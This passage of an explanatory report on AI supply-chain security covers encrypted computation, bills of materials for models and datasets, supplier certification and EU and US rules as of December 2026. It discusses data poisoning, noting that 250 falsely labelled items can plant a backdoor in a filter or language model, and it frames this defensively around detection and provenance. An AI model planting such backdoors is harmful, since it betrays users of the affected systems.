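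Protected hardware is still worth using. Without it, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read the weights, whereas all of these attacks require unusual skill or a visit to the machine. None of the published cases involves a real theft of a model. But new attacks are discovered often enough that a company shouldn't rely on attestation alone to protect its most valuable weights from outsiders.

### Calculating on data that stay encrypted

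Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on ciphertext without ever having the key. The toy RSA key from the first section shows the principle. With n = 143 and e = 7, the number 2 encrypts to 2⁷ mod 143 = 128, and 3 encrypts to 3⁷ mod 143 = 42. A server that knows neither number can multiply the ciphertexts:

128 × 42 mod 143 = 85

The owner decrypts 85 with the private key and gets 85⁴³ mod 143 = 6, which is 2 × 3.

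Unpadded RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted numbers, and it isn't secure. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication, which is enough for the matrix multiplications in a neural network. It hides the data by adding small random errors, which grow with each operation, and removing them takes a great deal of computing. Other operations, such as comparing two numbers, must be approximated with long series of additions and multiplications.

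Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several servers instead. Suppose a client wants to compute 3 × 7 without revealing the 7. She splits it into 60 and 48, whose sum leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. One server computes 3 × 60 mod 101 = 79 and the other computes 3 × 48 mod 101 = 43. She adds the results and gets 122 mod 101 = 21. Neither server learns anything about the 7 on its own, but they could recover it by combining their numbers, so the client has to trust that at least one of them is honest.

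Both servers knew the 3 in this example. If the model's weights are secret too, the servers must exchange messages for each layer of multiplications. If a language model needed 1,000 rounds of messages per token and each round took one millisecond, every token would take at least a second. If the servers were in different countries and each round took 50 milliseconds, every token would take at least 50 seconds.

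NSA and its partners recommend multi-party computation for training and running models across several organisations, but warn that the amount of computing such techniques require may limit their use. Either method might be practical for a small email filter, but both remain far slower than ordinary computing for a large language model, so companies that offer private chatbots use protected hardware despite its flaws.

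### Poisoned data stay poisoned

If the university group's dataset already contains 250 falsely labelled emails, the filter will learn the same backdoor even if the company keeps the data encrypted from storage through training.

Encryption can even help an attacker by preventing others from inspecting the data. A malware scanner can't detect malware inside an encrypted archive, and a hosting site can't search encrypted datasets for false labels or hidden programs. If the company used homomorphic encryption to have an outside firm train the filter, the firm's engineers couldn't see that 250 obvious frauds were marked as harmless. Someone with the key has to examine the plaintext before training. Before encrypting the data, the company needs to choose who will do this.

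## Bills of materials, certification and legal duties

Anyone checking a company's data for poisoning needs to know which datasets the company uses and which models were trained on them. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build an AI system. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to require one, along with an ordinary software bill of materials, which lists a program's libraries.

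According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials should include models and their data because AI is software. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a minimum set of entries for these bills. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends ten entries for each dataset, including its name, hash, licence and provenance, which covers who created the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it.

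### What a bill of materials contains

The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX began as a standard for ordinary software, and Suriyawongkul, Bennet and colleagues (2025) describe how volunteers and companies extended it to AI. SPDX 3.0 has one profile for AI systems and another for datasets. A dataset record can include fields for versions, sources and licences.

In CycloneDX, each model and each dataset is a separate component. In the example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, a model's entry lists the "ancestors" it was derived from and links to the entries for its training datasets.

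Suppose the email company fine-tuned another developer's model, SmallText, on the university group's emails. A simplified bill in the CycloneDX style might look like this:

| Component | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | email-fraud-filter 3.0 |
| Model | Ancestor | SmallText 1.2 |
| Model | Training dataset | Reference to fraud-emails 1 |
| Model | Technical limitation | Misses more fraud in languages other than English |
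| Dataset | Name and version | fraud-emails 1 |
| Dataset | Publisher | The university group |
| Dataset | Hash | Root 58 |

SmallText should have its own bill, listing the datasets its developer used.

### Finding every system that used a bad dataset

If the university group announces that version 1 contained 250 false labels, the company can find the affected systems in three steps.

1. Start a list with the bad dataset on it.
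2. Add every model whose bill names anything on the list as a training dataset or an ancestor. Repeat this until a pass adds nothing new.
3. Find every system that runs a model on the list.

The first pass of the search finds the fraud filter. The second finds a compressed version for phones, because its bill of materials lists the filter as an ancestor. The third finds no more models, so the company looks up which of its apps run either of the two. Signed provenance records allow the same search within one company, and bills of materials extend it across companies if every supplier publishes one.

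The search can follow only recorded links. If the engineer who compressed the filter left the ancestor field blank, the second pass finds nothing and the phone version stays in use. The bill doesn't show whether a blank field means that the model has no ancestor or that someone forgot to name it.

The G7 agencies want whoever writes a bill of materials to sign it. But a signed bill can still contain false entries or leave out a dataset, as can a signed provenance record.

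An outsider who never had a model's files may write its bill of materials. In that case, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says to record the model's hash as unknown. The group also warns that a bill of materials is not enough security by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. For poisoned data, these tools can help only after someone has discovered the problem and announced it.

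### How much publishers disclose

A bill of materials for most published models would contain little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They ran a free tool that builds a bill from whatever the publisher has posted, then checked which fields it could fill.

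| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill of materials had text in its description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. If 100 models were trained on a bad dataset and were typical of this sample, only about 39 of their bills would name any dataset, so a search of the bills would miss at least about 61 of the models.

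Some of these gaps probably result from the tool's limits. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many model pages on Hugging Face have a section with that title. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may affect which fields appear. The dataset figure is more believable because Hugging Face has a standard field for datasets, but the tool may have missed datasets that publishers named only in their text.

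The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. This is too high in one respect, because a fifth of the available points are for basics such as the bill's own serial number, which every bill had.

Publishers who linked to a research paper named a dataset in 65% of cases, compared with 35% for those who didn't link to one. This may be because researchers are more used to documenting their data.

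Large developers also disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale and found that training data was among the topics they were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two years are hard to compare because the researchers changed both the questions and the set of companies. The range is more informative, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. IBM's score shows that a company can evidently sell models and still document them well.

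SPDX promotes AI bills of materials, but its *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) describes many of them as incomplete or inaccurate. Wrong entries may be worse than missing ones, because someone searching the bill has no reason to doubt them.

### What a supplier could truthfully certify

In May 2025, NSA and its partners proposed that companies providing datasets or models attest that these are free from *known* compromised data. They proposed different wording for curators, who compile datasets. When publishing a dataset, curators would certify as best they can that it contains "no malicious or inaccurate material".

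The first wording is too easy to satisfy. A supplier who never checks its data can truthfully sign because it knows of no compromised items, while one who checks and finds 40 suspicious items has to investigate them before signing. The meaning of "known" is also unclear. Customers can consult CISA's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, but NSA and its partners name no equivalent list for datasets.

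A curator of a large web dataset could not honestly sign the second wording without the qualification about doing their best. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion captions from the open web, and some are certainly wrong. The same agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe precise methods.

A curator might instead examine a random sample. If a dataset of N items contains k poisoned ones, the chance that a sample of n items includes none of them is about

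(1 − n/N)ᵏ

In the language-model experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a dataset of five billion items contained 250 poisoned ones, a curator would have to examine about 60 million items to bring the chance of missing all 250 below 5%. At one second per item, that is roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Finding none would show only that the dataset probably contains fewer than 250 poisoned items, and even that assumes the reviewer recognises every poisoned item on sight.

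Curators can make more modest statements truthfully.

| Statement | Can a curator of billions of items certify it? |
|---|---|
| "The dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate" | No |
| "We know of no compromised items" | Yes, even without looking |
| "We hashed each item on the day we collected it" | Yes, if the collection program kept records |
| "Our filter caught 930 of 1,000 poisoned test items" | Yes, and an auditor can repeat the test |
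| "We will tell customers within three days if we learn of a bad item" | Yes, as a promise |

NSA and its partners also suggest that curators and model developers attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence such as test results. I think this is the best version of their proposal, because a customer can check the evidence. But a filter that catches 93% of the test items may catch none of a kind of poisoned data that the testers didn't think of.

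### Certification as a way to assign responsibility

A certificate that proves little about the data can still be useful, because it can determine who pays when something goes wrong. The customer can point to a specific false statement in it instead of arguing about what a careful supplier would have done.

Suppliers can also check data more cheaply than their customers can. If 200 companies use a dataset and a proper review costs $50,000, the curator can review it once for that price, while the customers would spend a total of $10 million reviewing it separately. A curator who has to pay for mistakes has a reason to do the review.

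This argument favours certificates about work the supplier did, such as filtering. The customer needs only the supplier's records to enforce one, and the contract can require the supplier to keep them. A certificate about "known" bad data is harder to enforce, because the customer would have to prove what the supplier knew.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend putting security requirements in contracts, along with rights to audit the supplier and limits on using the customer's data for training. The email company's contract with its training firm could require the firm to:

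- deliver a bill of materials with a hash for every dataset
- keep checkpoints and random seeds so that an auditor can re-run part of the training
- report any listed dataset that turns out to be bad within a fixed number of days
- pay for retraining if the model learned from a dataset missing from the bill.

A supplier's promise to cover losses from omissions in its bill of materials makes it expensive to leave something out, which no file format can do. But the promise is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. If retraining and lost customers cost the buyer $2 million and the supplier has $100,000, the buyer bears most of the loss.

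### What the law required in December 2026

Most of the advice above is voluntary. The G7 list and the May 2025 and March 2026 guides create no legal requirements. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 list could still help companies comply with parts of the EU AI Act, which binds them once its provisions take effect.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The text Mishcon de Reya quotes includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components, but only "where appropriate". A company that screens job applicants with a model built on another company's model could therefore dispute how much checking the law requires.

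That argument can wait, because the EU has postponed the duty in *Article 15* of the EU AI Act. The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Article 15 now applies from 2 August 2028. The email company's fraud filter probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 may never apply to it.

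Article 55 of the Act has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which would include protecting the weights from theft. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers and asked them for information about their security practices.

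The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, including routers. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. The requirement applies to products they put on the market from December 2027, so it will do little about old routers already in use.

In the United States, NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, and in August 2025 it proposed versions adapted to AI, including one for developers. The general catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but voluntary for private companies. The order to remove unsupported edge devices binds only federal civilian agencies.

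| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force, with extra time for older models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, support period | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Starts in December 2027 |
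| NIST's general security controls | US federal agencies | In force |
| G7 list and the joint guides on AI data and supply chains | Nobody | Voluntary |

### Suppliers that no contract reaches

Contracts and certificates depend on a supplier who has agreed to terms. The university group gives away its email dataset, and the people who download it may never contact the group. If the company asked the group to accept liability for false labels, the group would more likely stop publishing the dataset than pay for a review.

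The AI Act makes a similar allowance. Under Article 25, which also applies to high-risk systems, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The article exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. This seems to cover many free datasets. The exemption is sensible, because few people would share their work without it, but it leaves the company that uses the data responsible for checking them.

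Small developers often can't do that checking. NSA and its partners advise against using crawled data that a developer can't examine. A five-person firm that follows this advice will probably start from a larger developer's model instead, and that model may have been trained on the same web pages. The agencies also recommend caution with any model whose developer gives no assurances about its data, but a small customer has little power to demand such assurances.

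Hubs such as Hugging Face could do more, because nearly everyone uses them. They could require publishers to name their datasets before a model goes online, even though hosting a file doesn't mean vouching for it and a hub couldn't realistically certify millions of repositories. Maven Central's requirement for signatures suggests that most publishers would comply, though many would do it badly. When a field accepts any text, few of the entries can turn out to be useful, and there were only 211 real descriptions among 97,940 models. A hub could reduce this problem by accepting only a link to a specific version of a dataset, with its hash, or an explicit statement that the publisher won't disclose it.
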